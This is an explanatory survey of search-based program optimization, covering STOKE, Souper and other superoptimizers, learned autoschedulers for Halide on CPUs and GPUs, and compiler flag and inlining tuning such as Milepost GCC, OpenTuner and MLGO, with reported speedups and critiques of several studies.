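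Sorav Bansal and Alex Aiken took another approach to the long search times in 2006. Their system searched once, in advance, and stored the results as rewrites in a database. Each rewrite replaced a sequence of up to six instructions with a sequence of up to three. The system treated sequences that differed only in which registers they used as the same, which kept the database smaller. A compiler can then look up each short stretch of a program in the database, so the user never waits for a search. But some improvements can't be broken down into short steps that each make the code better.

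### STOKE's random search

Aiken also worked on STOKE, which does not try every possible sequence of instructions. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2013) describes how STOKE starts with one sequence and repeatedly changes it at random. This method can miss the best program, but it can work on much longer programs than an exhaustive search can. STOKE searches a large part of the instruction set of Intel-type 64-bit processors, which has nearly 400 kinds of instruction, some with as many as ten variations.

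Each candidate gets a cost, and lower is better:

$$\text{cost} = \text{wrongness on test inputs} + \text{estimated running time}$$

STOKE measures wrongness by running the candidate on 32 test inputs and counting the bits in which its outputs differ from those of the original program. It adds a penalty for errors such as reading from a forbidden memory address. Counting bits shows which programs are closer to correct, so it can guide the search in a way that a simple pass or fail could not. STOKE estimates running time by adding up the typical delays of the instructions. This estimate ignores the processor's ability to carry out several instructions at once, so at the end STOKE times the best candidates and picks the fastest.

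A strict count of wrong bits turned out to be a poor guide for the search. Suppose the right answer is 1111 in one register, but the candidate leaves 0000 there and puts 1111 in another. All four bits count as wrong, even though the candidate calculated the right value. STOKE therefore looks for the closest value in any register and adds a small penalty if it is in the wrong place. In a test on one routine, the search with this rule found a correct program, while the search with the strict count did little better than chance in the same time.

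About half of the random edits change an operand, which is a register or constant that an instruction uses. The rest are split evenly between changing the kind of instruction, swapping two instructions, and replacing a whole instruction with a random one or with an empty slot. Empty slots let the program get shorter or longer, up to 50 instructions.

STOKE always accepts an edit that lowers the cost or leaves it the same. It sometimes accepts one that raises the cost, with probability

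$$P(\text{accept}) = \min\left(1,\; e^{-\beta \,\times\, \text{cost increase}}\right), \qquad \beta = 0.1$$

An edit that raises the cost by 10 is accepted with probability *e*⁻¹, or 37%. If it raises the cost by 50, the probability is *e*⁻⁵, about 1 in 150. The rule comes from the Metropolis algorithm, which physicists published in 1953. If the search never accepted an edit that raised the cost, it would get stuck at the first program that no single edit can improve.

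The rule also saves time. STOKE draws the random number first and works out the largest increase it would accept. If the number is 0.5, the limit is ln 2 ÷ 0.1, or about 6.9. It can then stop testing a candidate as soon as the total goes over the limit. For one routine, this nearly tripled the number of candidates STOKE considered per second.

An early version of STOKE could turn unoptimized code into code as good as a compiler's best, but rarely as good as an expert's. Compilers improve code through many small changes, and random edits can follow the same path. An expert may use a different method. To reach that method by small edits, the search would have to build it beside the old one, raising the cost all the way, and then delete the old one. A detour that adds 50 to the cost has a 1 in 150 chance of being accepted, whether it takes one step or ten, because the probabilities of accepting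 each step multiply. The chance of completing the detour is lower still, since the search must also happen to propose the right edits.

Schkufza and colleagues therefore split the search into two phases. The first starts from random instructions and looks for a program that gives the right outputs, regardless of speed. The second tries to speed up the original program and each correct one found in the first phase. The first phase works when a program can be made correct gradually, with each useful instruction lowering the cost function's value.

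STOKE chooses each type of edit with fixed odds, regardless of which edits have helped before. In *Learning to superoptimize programs*, Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues (2016) trained a system to choose the odds. On short bit-manipulation programs not used in training, uniform odds reduced the cost to 54% of its starting value on average, while learned odds reduced it to 32%. A neural network that adjusted the odds to each program did hardly better than one learned set for all programs, possibly because these programs resemble one another.

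### The final proof

When a candidate passes all 32 tests, STOKE translates it and the original into logical formulas about bits and gives both to a theorem prover. The prover looks for a starting state of the registers and memory from which the two programs give different outputs. If no such state exists, they are equivalent. If the prover finds one, STOKE adds it to the tests, so later candidates with the same mistake will fail them.

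Proof is too slow to use on every candidate. Schkufza and colleagues could check well under 100 candidates a second by proof, while their emulator ran nearly 500,000 tests a second. Massalin faced the same choice 25 years earlier and gave up the exact check, but STOKE kept it for the few candidates that reach the end of the search.

The prover still could not handle two or more 64-bit multiplications or divisions in one query, so STOKE treats each one as a black box that gives the same output whenever its inputs are the same. A later version added a few special rules for these operations.

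### Montgomery multiplication

STOKE's best-known result is a routine from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The routine is part of Montgomery multiplication, a method for arithmetic on very large whole numbers. It multiplies two 64-bit numbers, one of which is supplied as two halves, and adds two more numbers to the 128-bit product.

Schkufza and colleagues started from 116 lines of code that the LLVM compiler had produced with optimization turned off. STOKE reduced them to 11 instructions, 16 lines fewer than gcc produced at optimization level 3. The new code ran 1.6 times as fast as gcc's and slightly faster than the assembly code that an expert had written for OpenSSL. The theorem prover confirmed that the new code was equivalent to the original.

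Most of the gain came from a change of method. gcc's code splits the numbers into halves, does four multiplications and adds up the pieces, much as people do long multiplication on paper. STOKE's version uses a single processor instruction that produces the whole 128-bit product. Getting the inputs into the registers that this instruction needs takes some odd-looking steps, such as copying half of a register onto itself to set the other half to zero. No series of short improvements leads from gcc's code to this version, so Bansal and Aiken's database could not have produced it.

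The other tests included 25 short bit-manipulation programs. STOKE usually matched the compilers and sometimes beat them by finding a different method. Each of the two phases had 30 minutes on a cluster of 40 dual-core machines. That much computation is reasonable for a routine that millions of computers will run, but not for ordinary compiling.

### Loops, tests and two replications

STOKE handles only code without loops, so in a program with a loop, it works on the loop-free stretches. One test program went through a linked list, a chain of items in memory, and doubled each number. STOKE improved the body of the loop, but its code still fetched the current position from memory on every pass. gcc's code was faster because it kept the position in a register.

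Partial credit can also mislead the search. One of the bit-manipulation programs rounds a number up to the next power of two. Any power of two has a single 1 bit, so a program that always returns zero is wrong by only one bit per test. It looks nearly perfect but contains no useful part of the calculation. The first phase failed on the rounding program and two others like it, though the second phase still brought the original code up to the compilers' level.

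Two bachelor's theses at Delft University of Technology retested STOKE. *Evaluating STOKE* (Kowalewski, 2022) repeated four of the original experiments. STOKE reduced a routine that counts the 1 bits in a number to a single instruction, and the result took 10 to 14% less time than gcc's version. Its versions of a short vector calculation and the linked-list code ran at about the same speed as gcc's, although the 2013 paper had reported a clear gain on the vector calculation.

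The largest gain Kowalewski measured in the thesis was a 51% reduction in running time, on a function that takes four numbers, *x*, *a*, *b* and *c*. It returns *a* if *x* equals *c*, *b* if *x* equals *a*, and otherwise *c*. But the code printed in the thesis always returns *c*, which is wrong in both special cases. Random tests would hardly ever reveal the mistake, because two random 32-bit numbers are almost never equal. The 51% is therefore poor evidence of a real speedup. In the 2013 paper, STOKE's version of the same function included both comparisons.

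Kowalewski also tried new programs. One ran a long series of checks but always returned zero, and gcc reduced it to code that just returned zero. STOKE left some useless jumps in place, and its code was at least 13% slower than gcc's. Another program, which found the shortest route between cities, crashed after STOKE rewrote part of it, although the new code had passed all of STOKE's tests.

Schaap (2022), in *Evaluating Stochastic Floating-Point Superoptimization with STOKE*, studied a STOKE extension for floating-point numbers that relied on tests without a final proof. Every version of the signum function it produced was wrong for zero. The tests missed the error because a random floating-point number is almost never exactly zero, whereas Massalin had put zero among the first test inputs by hand. Another rewrite ran forever on some inputs. The best gain over a recent gcc was 1.07%. Schaap's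 programs had more loops and jumps than those STOKE was built for, so the results don't contradict the Montgomery result, but they suggest that much of STOKE's reliability came from the proof.

### Souper and the price of proof

Souper applies superoptimization inside LLVM, the set of compiler components that Clang is built on. LLVM first translates a program into an intermediate language that is the same for every processor. Souper searches for improvements in that language rather than in machine instructions, so one improvement can help on many kinds of machine.

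Souper picks an instruction that produces a whole number and gathers the earlier instructions on which the result depends. It then lists possible replacements, from a few to several hundred, and passes them to a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. To check whether *x* × 2 can become a shift of *x* by one bit, the solver searches for an *x* that makes the two results differ. None exists, so the replacement is safe. *Superoptimization of WebAssembly Bytecode* (2020) notes that this exact check replaces Massalin's test inputs. The paper also gives an example in which the surrounding code guarantees that a number is never zero, so Souper can replace a test for "not zero" with the constant "true".

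The search is slow because most candidates are wrong and the solver has to reject them one by one. *PrediPrune* (Ishimwe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) generated about 642,000 candidates to train a classifier, and only 8.3% were valid. It reports that compiling SPEC CPU 2017, a standard set of test programs, with Souper takes about 37 hours, even when all the programs compile in parallel. The main experiment took 654 hours when added up across programs. It covered at most 2,000 code fragments per program, out of more than 362,000 in total, with a limit of five minutes per fragment.

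The 38% reduction in running time that the paper's introduction attributes to Souper is probably not a measured speedup. The paper's results give the same figure as a reduction in Souper's own cost estimate, which assigns each instruction a number of cycles. Whole programs may gain much less.

Two pruning methods reduce the work. The earlier one quickly checks which values each part of the code can take, and it cut the 654 hours to 363. Ishimwe and colleagues added a small neural network that predicts which candidates the solver would reject, which cut the total to 320. A wrong prediction can make the search miss an improvement but can't let in an incorrect one, because the solver still checks every remaining candidate. Storing earlier answers brought the total down to 244 hours. The store doesn't take up much memory. According to *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (2018), Souper's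 used 362 megabytes after Souper had compiled LLVM itself, about 3.5 million lines of code.

Souper works on ordinary whole-number instructions. Minotaur, which Zhengyang Liu, Stefan Mada and John Regehr published in 2024, extends this kind of search to vector instructions.

### From single finds to compiler rules

Most programmers benefit from superoptimizers without running one, because compiler developers copy the sequences that superoptimizers discover into compilers as rules. Granlund and Kenner did this in 1992. They wanted gcc to avoid conditional jumps on IBM's RS/6000 processor, so they used their superoptimizer to look for jump-free ways to compare two numbers. It found a sequence of at most three instructions for each of the 16 comparisons they needed. Some of the processor's designers had believed that many of these comparisons had no such sequence. Granlund and Kenner then added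 the sequences to gcc by hand as patterns, which the compiler could use with almost no extra work.

*Souper* (2017) reports that some of Souper's finds likewise became hand-written rules in LLVM, and that the developers of Microsoft's C++ compiler could also act on its suggestions. The part of LLVM that holds most rules of this kind now has over 50,000 lines of hand-written code.

The hard step is to turn one find into a general rule. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, give this example, where ⊕ is "exclusive or" and & keeps only the bits that are 1 in both numbers:

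$$((x \oplus 173)\ \&\ 94) \oplus 57 \;\Rightarrow\; (x\ \&\ 94) \oplus 53$$

The rewrite saves an operation, but programs seldom contain these exact constants. The general rule replaces 173, 94 and 57 with any constants *C*₁, *C*₂ and *C*₃, and computes the new constant as (*C*₁ & *C*₂) ⊕ *C*₃. Here 173 & 94 is 12, and 12 ⊕ 57 is 53. Seeing the pattern takes some skill, and in one LLVM discussion a maintainer admitted they didn't know how to generalize a particular rewrite.

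Hydra, a 2024 system based on Souper, searches for the general rule automatically. Liao and colleagues had a language model propose it instead. A separate program, Alive2, uses a solver to look for inputs on which the rule would change the result, and the model tries again if the rule fails. Another check estimates whether the new code is faster. On 81 whole-number rewrites, this method produced a valid general rule for 74 and Hydra for 35. It also worked for 16 of 21 rewrites involving fractional numbers or memory, which Hydra can't handle. The models might have seen some published rules in training, so the team included 41 whole-number cases that developers reported only after the models' training data ended. The method succeeded on 38 of these and Hydra on 12, so memorization is an unlikely explanation.

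### Language models that rewrite whole programs

Language models can also do the searching. In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) collected 8,072 programs from programming contests and compiled them with gcc at optimization level 3. The assembly code averaged 130 lines and included loops, far beyond what earlier superoptimizers could handle. A model received each C program with gcc's assembly code and had to write faster assembly code.

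Wei and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters by trial and error. A rewrite that failed any test scored zero, and one that passed them all scored its speedup over gcc's code. Unlike STOKE's cost, this score gives no credit for being nearly right. But the model could already write code well enough that 61.4% of its rewrites passed the tests before this training. Afterwards, 95.0% passed, and the average speedup on 200 programs not used in training rose from 1.10 to 1.46. Claude Opus 4, a much larger general-purpose model from 2025, reached 1.43 without special training, although only 51.5% of its rewrites passed. These averages count a failed or slower rewrite as a speedup of 1, since a user could use gcc's version instead.

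The speedups are larger than most of those in the Delft theses, and on longer programs, but there is no proof that the optimized code is correct. The tests ran 96.2% of the lines and took 87.3% of the branches on average. A test can run a line and still miss the input on which it goes wrong, as STOKE's unproven rewrites showed. Wei and colleagues therefore offer the method to supplement safer compiler techniques, not replace them.

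## How does Halide choose a fast schedule automatically?

Superoptimizers have to check that each new program still computes the right result. Halide, a programming language for image processing that MIT released in 2012, avoids most of that work by splitting a program into two parts. The algorithm defines the value of every pixel. The schedule sets the order in which the computer calculates those values, where it stores them, and which it calculates at the same time. Every valid schedule produces the same image, so a search can compare schedules on speed alone.

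Image-processing programs are often long chains of stages, each of which does little arithmetic on the data it loads. Much of the possible speedup comes from fitting the stages together so that data stays in cache, which a library of separately tuned routines can't do. One filter used in Photoshop has 99 stages. *Halide* (Ragan-Kelley, Barnes and colleagues, 2013) reports that Adobe took several months to develop its own version, including two to three weeks of optimization. The Halide version took a day to write and, with an automatically chosen schedule, ran 1.7 times as fast as comparable Adobe code.

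### Scheduling a blur

A simple blur shows what a schedule has to decide. It replaces each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it, in two stages. The horizontal stage, *h*, averages each pixel with its left and right neighbours. The vertical stage, *v*, averages three of those results, one above the other:

$$h(x,y) = \frac{in(x-1,y) + in(x,y) + in(x+1,y)}{3}, \qquad v(x,y) = \frac{h(x,y-1) + h(x,y) + h(x,y+1)}{3}$$

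These formulas are the whole algorithm. One possible schedule computes the horizontal stage for the entire image and then the vertical stage. This schedule repeats no work, and the cores can divide the pixels among themselves in any way. But for an image of 3,072 by 2,048 pixels, at two bytes per value, the horizontal results take up 12.6 megabytes. Most of them are no longer in the nearest caches by the time the vertical stage needs them.

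Another schedule recomputes the horizontal values for each output pixel, just before using them. This needs almost no storage, but the program computes each horizontal value three times because three output pixels depend on it.

Tiling is a compromise. To produce a 32-by-32 tile of the output, the program first computes 34 rows of 32 horizontal values, because the tile also needs one row above it and one below. These values take up about two kilobytes and fit easily in the nearest cache. The two extra rows add 6.25% to the work of the horizontal stage. The cores can still process different tiles at the same time.

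The program can also keep a sliding window of the last three horizontal rows as it moves down the image. This avoids repeated work, but the program must compute the rows in order, so only the pixels within a row can run in parallel. Cutting the image into strips of eight rows, each with its own sliding window, restores most of the parallelism. Each strip needs ten horizontal rows to produce its eight output rows.

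| Schedule | Average times each horizontal value is computed | Most operations between computing a value and using it | Pixels that can run in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole horizontal stage first | 1 | 18.9 million | 6.3 million |
| Recompute for each pixel | 3 | 9 | 6.3 million |
| Sliding window | 1 | 18,432 | 3,072 |
| 32-by-32 tiles | 1.06 | 3,264 | 6.3 million |
| Sliding windows in strips | 1.25 | 18,432 | 786,432 |

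The tiled version ran ten times as fast as the version that finished the horizontal stage first, although both used cores and vector instructions in the same way. The strips were 10% faster than the tiles on one machine and 10% slower on another.

An expert can write the same optimizations in C++, but they get mixed in with the code for the calculation. *Halide* (Ragan-Kelley, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reports that a blur took 6.5 milliseconds per million pixels in plain C++, 0.30 in hand-optimized C++, and 0.29 in Halide, where the schedule was two short statements. Trying another tile size in Halide means changing a number, whereas in the C++ version it can mean rewriting the loops.

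### The first automatic schedulers

Choosing the schedule is still hard. Ragan-Kelley and colleagues had two professional Halide developers each schedule three programs they had never scheduled before, which took them about an hour per program. An exhaustive search is infeasible. The team estimated that the 99-stage Photoshop filter has at least 10⁷²⁰ schedules.

Halide's 2013 autotuner chose schedules by timing them, as ATLAS does with block sizes. It kept a population of 128 schedules, combined and randomly altered the faster ones, and compiled and ran the results. On an ordinary processor, the schedules it found ran 1.2 to 4.4 times as fast as the best published expert code on all five test programs. But tuning took two hours to two days per program, and a schedule tuned for one image size could be slow for another. A blur schedule tuned for 30-megapixel images took 16 times as long on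 a 0.3-megapixel image as one tuned for that size.

In 2016, Halide gained an autoscheduler that used a simple hand-written cost model instead of timing schedules. It was quick, but it considered only one level of tiling and used fixed rules for most other choices. A wider search would include better schedules but also many worse ones, so it would need a more accurate cost model to tell them apart.

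### Building a schedule backwards

Adams, Ma and colleagues trained such a model and used it to search a much larger space of schedules (*Learning to Optimize Halide with Tree Search and Random Programs*, 2019). Their autoscheduler works back from the program's output to its input, because the region each stage must compute depends on the stages that use it.

Halide's autoscheduler makes two decisions for each stage. The first is where in the existing loops to compute and store the stage's values: all at once, tile by tile, or at each point of use. The second is how to tile the stage and divide the work among cores and vector instructions. A program with *n* stages therefore takes 2*n* decisions, but each can have many options because there are many possible tile sizes.

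The autoscheduler uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial schedules, here 32. At each decision, it extends all 32 in every way the search allows, predicts how long each result would take to run, and keeps the 32 with the shortest predicted times. If each partial schedule had 500 possible extensions, it would score 16,000. Keeping only one partial schedule, known as greedy search, is faster but can't recover from an early choice that turns out badly.

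Rules cut the number of options further. For instance, the search rejects most schedules that compute any value more than ten times, and it divides work among cores only in the outermost loop.

At first, the 32 places tended to fill up with schedules that differed only in tile size. Adams and colleagues therefore run the search five times. The first pass penalizes schedules with the same broad structure as a better one, so that different structures survive. Later passes work out the details of the most promising structures. A single pass with 160 places took about as long, but its schedules were no better than those from greedy search.

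### A cost model trained on random programs

The cost model takes two kinds of input for each stage. The first, which doesn't depend on the schedule, is a count of the stage's operations, such as additions and multiplications, along with the pattern in which it reads other stages. The second is a list of 39 features, most of which do depend on the schedule, including how often the program allocates storage, how many values it computes, how many bytes it touches at various loop levels, and how many separate stretches of memory those bytes occupy.

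A small neural network turns these features into 27 coefficients per stage. Each one multiplies a term that the team designed by hand to grow in proportion to running time:

$$\text{predicted time} = \sum_{\text{stages}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{27} c_i\, t_i$$

One term is the number of storage allocations. The tiled blur makes 6,144, one per tile, so if the network predicted 50 nanoseconds for each, they would add 0.3 milliseconds to the estimate. Predicting the total time directly would have required a larger network that was harder to train, because running times vary widely.

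The search only needs the model to rank schedules correctly, mainly the fast ones. Training therefore measures errors in speed, relative to the fastest schedule of the same program, instead of errors in time. Suppose four schedules take 1, 2, 100 and 200 milliseconds. Their relative speeds are 1, 0.5, 0.01 and 0.005, so confusing the two fast schedules is a much larger error than confusing the two slow ones.

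The training programs came from a generator that strings together common operations from image processing and neural networks. They didn't have to do anything useful, because the model evaluates each stage only in its immediate surroundings. Five rounds of training were enough. In each round, a cluster of machines scheduled 10,000 random programs in 32 ways each and timed the roughly 320,000 results. The first round used a model with random coefficients to choose the schedules. Each later round used the newly trained model, so the training data came to resemble what the search would encounter.

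All this timing happens once for each type of processor, before anyone schedules a real program. The autoscheduler then took 166 seconds to consider 1.47 million schedules for a lens-blur program, the slowest case in the tests. If compiling and timing each schedule had taken three seconds, the same search would have taken 51 days.

### How good were the predictions?

Adams and colleagues tested the autoscheduler on 16 real applications that were not in the model's training data, including camera processing, matrix multiplication and a neural network. On a high-end Intel processor, they compared its schedules with those from Halide's 2016 autoscheduler and those written by experts.

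| Method | Schedules timed on the machine | Average gain in speed over the 2016 autoscheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | None | 50% |
| Beam search | None | 75% |
| 32 promising schedules, about ten minutes | 32 | 95% |
| Repeated timing and retraining, three hours | Many more | 135% |
| Human experts | As they chose | 70% |

Beam search did about as well as the experts without timing any schedules. One unusually poor schedule, written by a co-creator of Halide, lowers the experts' average. Without that program, their gain rises to 110%, and only the three-hour method still beats them. The claim that the autoscheduler "significantly" beat human experts therefore depends on letting it time schedules.

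The larger search space and the better search both contributed to the gain. When Adams and colleagues restricted beam search to the schedules the 2016 version could consider, the gain fell from 75% to 28%.

The team also tried 100 new random programs from the same generator. The model's predictions closely matched the measured times on these programs (a squared correlation of 0.96), and timing candidate schedules brought no further gain. Timing did help on the real applications, which suggests that the model was less accurate on programs unlike its training data. Retraining the model on the application in question helped only a little, with beam search producing code 82% faster than the baseline, compared with 75% before. Most of the gain in the three-hour method therefore came from timing more candidates and keeping the fastest.

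Some of the model's errors have known causes. To save time, it analyzes only the middle pass of each tiled loop and treats the others as similar. When a program adds a matrix to its own transpose (the matrix with its rows and columns swapped), the middle pass needs unusually little data, so the model can badly underestimate the cost. The model also has to predict what the rest of the compiler will do to the code after the search.

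### The trouble with unfinished schedules

Beam search adds another source of error. The model learned from complete programs, but the search uses it to compare schedules that don't yet cover every stage. Adams and colleagues handled this by treating the unscheduled stages as inputs that already exist, and making optimistic assumptions where the missing decisions affect the cost. In the blur, the search might choose very short tiles for the vertical stage before the cost estimate includes the horizontal work those tiles repeat.

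In *ProTuner*, Haj-Ali, Genc and colleagues (2020) argued that these errors build up from one decision to the next. They first tried training the model to predict the finished program's running time from a partial schedule, but this worked poorly because one partial schedule can lead to many different final ones. ProTuner instead uses Monte Carlo tree search. Before each decision, it completes the schedule many times, mostly at random, and scores only the complete versions. It more often tries options that have scored well on average, but still tries neglected ones. It then takes the step that led to the best complete schedule.

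On the same 16 applications, different versions of ProTuner produced code that was on average 1.06 to 1.36 times as fast as beam search's, and up to 3.25 times as fast on one program. The best versions also timed the leading candidates before each decision. When beam search could also time its results and both methods had 15 minutes per program, ProTuner's fastest version still led by a factor of 1.35. These results support the criticism fairly strongly.

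ProTuner's results also show that relying too much on the model can lead to slower code. Among the versions that used timing, searching for one second before each decision gave faster code than searching for 30 seconds. Haj-Ali and colleagues think the longer search found schedules that exploited the model's errors. The versions with timing chose schedules with longer predicted run times than the other versions did, yet their code ran faster.

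In *Value Function Based Performance Optimization of Deep Learning Workloads* (2020), Steiner, Cummins and colleagues again tried to predict how well a partial schedule would turn out, and had more success. Using these predictions, a greedy search took seconds instead of hours to find schedules for neural networks that ran 2.6 times as fast as Halide's. They tested the method only on neural networks, so the results don't show that it would do as well on long image-processing programs.

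### Scheduling for graphics processors

The search is larger for a graphics processor, or GPU, which runs thousands of threads in groups called blocks. The threads in a block share a small, fast memory, and each thread has its own registers. A schedule has to divide every stage among blocks, threads and the loops inside each thread, and specify which memory holds the results. A chain of only 14 image filters can produce almost three million options.

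*Efficient Automatic Scheduling of Imaging and Vision Pipelines for the GPU* (Anderson, Adams and colleagues, 2021) extended the 2019 method to deal with this. Its autoscheduler groups options with the same loop structure and scores only a small random sample from each group, about ten from a group of 1,000. A quick first pass also finds the stages that take the least time to run and fixes their schedules, leaving more search time for the slower ones. The autoscheduler also saves its analysis of parts that appear in many schedules. Together, these changes cut the average time for one beam search from 372 to 7.6 seconds. The sampling and the quick first pass also led to schedules about 1.2 times as fast, probably because they made the search consider a wider variety of structures.

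On 17 programs, choosing a schedule by prediction alone gave code that ran 1.07 times as fast as code from the best earlier GPU autoscheduler for Halide. Timing the five most promising schedules raised this to 1.30. Timing 1,600 schedules and retraining the model along the way raised it to 1.66, but took between 9 and 71 minutes per program.

Timing the schedules mattered more here than on ordinary processors because the model's predictions were less accurate. Before retraining, they were only weakly related to the measured times for most programs. The schedule that the model ranked first took on average 48% longer than the fastest one in its batch, compared with 106% longer for a schedule chosen at random.

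With full tuning, the GPU autoscheduler reached 0.95 times the speed of the best expert schedules. This test was harder than the one in 2019 because the experts kept improving their schedules during the project to try to beat the autoscheduler's times. One expert spent days on a single program. The experts also used techniques that the autoscheduler could not, such as passing data directly between threads. The autoscheduler was still faster on most programs, with its largest gains on the most complicated ones.

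### Use and later work

By 2018, Halide code was processing every photograph taken on Google's Pixel phones, and Google Photos, YouTube, Instagram and Adobe also used it. Programmers can write their own schedules, so an autoscheduler may not have chosen the ones in these products. Adams and colleagues have since added the core of the 2019 autoscheduler to Halide, and Qualcomm documents how to use it for the Hexagon processors in its phone chips. Halide's official tutorial, *Generating a schedule*, still demonstrates the 2016 version.

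Halide suits calculations on regular grids. *Effect of Abstractions and Prompting Strategies on LLM-Guided High-Performance Optimizations* (2026) reports that other algorithms can need awkward workarounds that slow the program down. *A Reinforcement Learning Environment for Automatic Code Optimization in the MLIR Compiler* (2024) criticizes the autoscheduler as slow because it explores millions of candidates. That criticism is fair for the largest programs, but the quickest search in the 2019 tests took a third of a second.

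Later systems have changed how the search generates schedules more than how it checks them. In *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025), a language model generates a schedule and refines it over repeated trials. TVM and its autoscheduler Ansor apply Halide's ideas to neural networks, and *Toward Compiler World Models* (2026) adds a new learned model to TVM's search. That model predicts the effect of a series of scheduling steps, but it only ranks the candidates, and the final measure is still their running time on the machine.

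## What has search added to general-purpose compilers?

Halide's autoschedulers work only on programs written in Halide, while a general-purpose compiler such as GCC or Clang has to improve any C or C++ code it is given. It does this in passes, each of which makes one kind of change, such as deleting code that has no effect or replacing a function call with a copy of the function (inlining). Search can choose which passes to run and in what order, and it can set the thresholds inside a pass, such as the maximum size of a function to inline. Compiler engineers settled both by hand over decades, and most users pick one of their presets, such as -O3 for speed or -Oz for small code size.

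### Why the order of passes matters

Suppose a function takes a number and a mode. It doubles the number if the mode is 1 and otherwise does a long calculation. Another function calls it with the mode set to 1. If the compiler inlines the call before simplifying, the mode in the inlined code is always 1, so the compiler can delete the long calculation and keep only the doubling. If it simplifies first, the mode could still have any value, so it deletes nothing, and inlining then copies the long calculation into the caller.

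Simplifying before inlining is better for a function that contains useless code of its own, because it may make the function small enough for the compiler to inline. Running some passes several times helps but slows compilation.

Ten compiler passes, each run once, can go in 3,628,800 different orders. If compiling and timing a program took one second, trying them all would take six weeks. In the early 2000s, researchers instead used genetic algorithms, which combined and randomly altered the best pass sequences, much as Halide's 2013 autotuner did with schedules. On a set of embedded programs, which run inside devices and often have to meet deadlines, one such search cut the worst-case running time by 7% on average compared with the compiler's fixed order. The searches were slow, but developers of embedded software could accept a long final compilation.

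### Predicting good settings from a program's features

Compilers let users turn many optimizations on or off with flags. In *Milepost GCC*, Fursin, Kashnikov and colleagues (2011) tried 1,000 random combinations of 88 GCC optimizations on MiBench, a collection of small programs for tasks such as image processing and encryption. With the best combination for each program, the programs ran on average 1.40 times as fast as with -O3 on an AMD processor, 1.33 times as fast on Intel and 1.15 times as fast on ARC, a simpler embedded processor. Picking the best of 1,000 timings favours lucky measurements, so the true gains may be slightly smaller. A search needed about 70 trials on average to get 95% of the available speedup.

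Milepost GCC is a modified compiler meant to predict good flags without searching anew for each program. It describes a function by 56 numbers, including how many instructions, branches and function calls it contains. For each training program, it collects the flag combinations that came within 2% of the best speedup and calculates how often each flag was on. For a new program, it finds the most similar training program and gives each flag its most common setting among that program's good combinations.

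Copying the single best combination from the most similar program often worked badly, because a random combination includes many flags that make no difference to one program but slow another down. Counting flags across many good combinations filters most of these out.

On ARC, the predicted flags beat -O3 by 11% on average with no trial runs of the new program, compared with 15% for the best of 1,000 trials. Training took a few weeks. A second prediction method, based on decision trees, gained only 5%.

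Fursin and colleagues also tested Berkeley DB, a widely used database library of about 200,000 lines. They compared its three most time-consuming functions with the training programs and tried the flags that had worked best for the five closest matches. The library's running time improved by about 17%. This is good evidence that the method can help with real software, though it took several trials rather than a single prediction.

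### Dividing trials among several search methods

Some search methods work well when small changes to the settings have small effects, and others do better when the effects are erratic. A user seldom knows in advance which kind of problem they have. *OpenTuner* (Ansel, Kamil and colleagues, 2014) therefore presents a toolkit that runs several methods at once and gives more trials to those that are finding improvements. The methods share their results, so one can build on settings that another found.

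Each trial goes to the method *t* with the highest score:

$$\text{score}_t = \text{credit}_t + C\sqrt{\frac{2\lg |H|}{H_t}}$$

Here |*H*| is the number of recent trials that OpenTuner takes into account, *H*ₜ is how many of them method *t* received, and *C* is a constant. The square root is larger for methods that have had few trials, so OpenTuner keeps checking on them. The credit measures how often a method has found a new best program, with more weight on its latest trials:

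$$\text{credit}_t = \frac{2}{n(n+1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,v_i$$

Here *n* equals *H*ₜ, and *v*ᵢ is 1 if the method's *i*-th trial produced a new best and 0 otherwise. A method with four trials gets a credit of 2/20 × 4 = 0.4 if only the last one succeeded, and 2/20 × 1 = 0.1 if only the first one did.

For GCC, OpenTuner searched over four optimization levels, 176 flags that could be on, off or left alone, and 145 numerical parameters, many of them thresholds inside passes. The flags alone allow about 10⁸⁴ combinations. The best result, which was not typical, ran 2.8 times as fast as code compiled with -O3.

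Ansel and colleagues also found settings that made a small ray tracer, a program that computes images by following rays of light, run 1.47 times as fast as it did with -O3. Part of that gain may have come from a setting that lets GCC rearrange fractional arithmetic in ways that can change the result, which -O3 does not allow. The winning settings also turned off a group of passes that GCC labels "expensive optimizations". The sample tuner in the OpenTuner paper checks that a program runs without an error, but not that its output is right.

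### Training a network to decide when to inline

Flag tuning has to start again for each new program, or at least requires finding a similar one. Google wanted a compiler that made better decisions on all programs without searching while programmers used it. In *MLGO*, Trofin, Qian and colleagues (2021) rejected automatic tuning of the existing thresholds because, in their experience, values that suited one program often didn't suit another. Instead, they replaced LLVM's rule for deciding whether to inline each call.

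LLVM's own rule estimates how large the function will be after inlining and compares that with a threshold, which depends on things such as how often the program makes the call. MLGO instead uses a small neural network to decide whether to inline each call. The network's input is 11 numbers about the call, such as the size of both functions, how many other places call the same function, and how many of the inputs are constants.

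The goal was smaller programs, which matter for phones and other devices with limited storage. Inlining usually adds code, but it can also remove some. If a function has only one caller, the compiler can delete the original after copying it. In principle, the reward for inlining one call is

$$\text{reward} = \text{caller's size before} - \text{caller's size after} + \text{size of the called function, if deleted}$$

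Suppose the caller takes up 100 bytes and grows to 125 when the compiler inlines a 40-byte function. If nothing else needs the inlined function, the reward is 100 − 125 + 40 = 15 bytes saved. If other code still calls it, the program grows by 25 bytes.

The compiler can't calculate this reward when it makes the decision, because later passes will change the size of both functions. Trofin and colleagues therefore scored all the decisions in a file together. They compiled the file using the network's choices and compared its size with the size under LLVM's own rule. Training made all the network's choices in that file more likely if the file was smaller, and less likely if it was larger. This signal is crude because a good choice can be made less likely by bad ones in the same file, so training needs more data. To speed up training, they first taught the network to imitate LLVM's rule.

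The team also tried evolution strategies, which randomly change the network's internal numbers and shift them towards the changes that gave smaller code. The team trained both methods on a Google search application with more than 28,000 files. The table shows how much smaller that application became than with -Oz.

| Training method | Network | Size reduction | Parallel jobs | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
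| Policy gradient (scoring choices as above) | 2 hidden layers | 4.95% | 100 | 12 hours |
| Evolution strategies | 2 hidden layers | 3.74% | 488 | 60 hours |
| Evolution strategies | 4 hidden layers | 5.94% | 488 | 150 hours |

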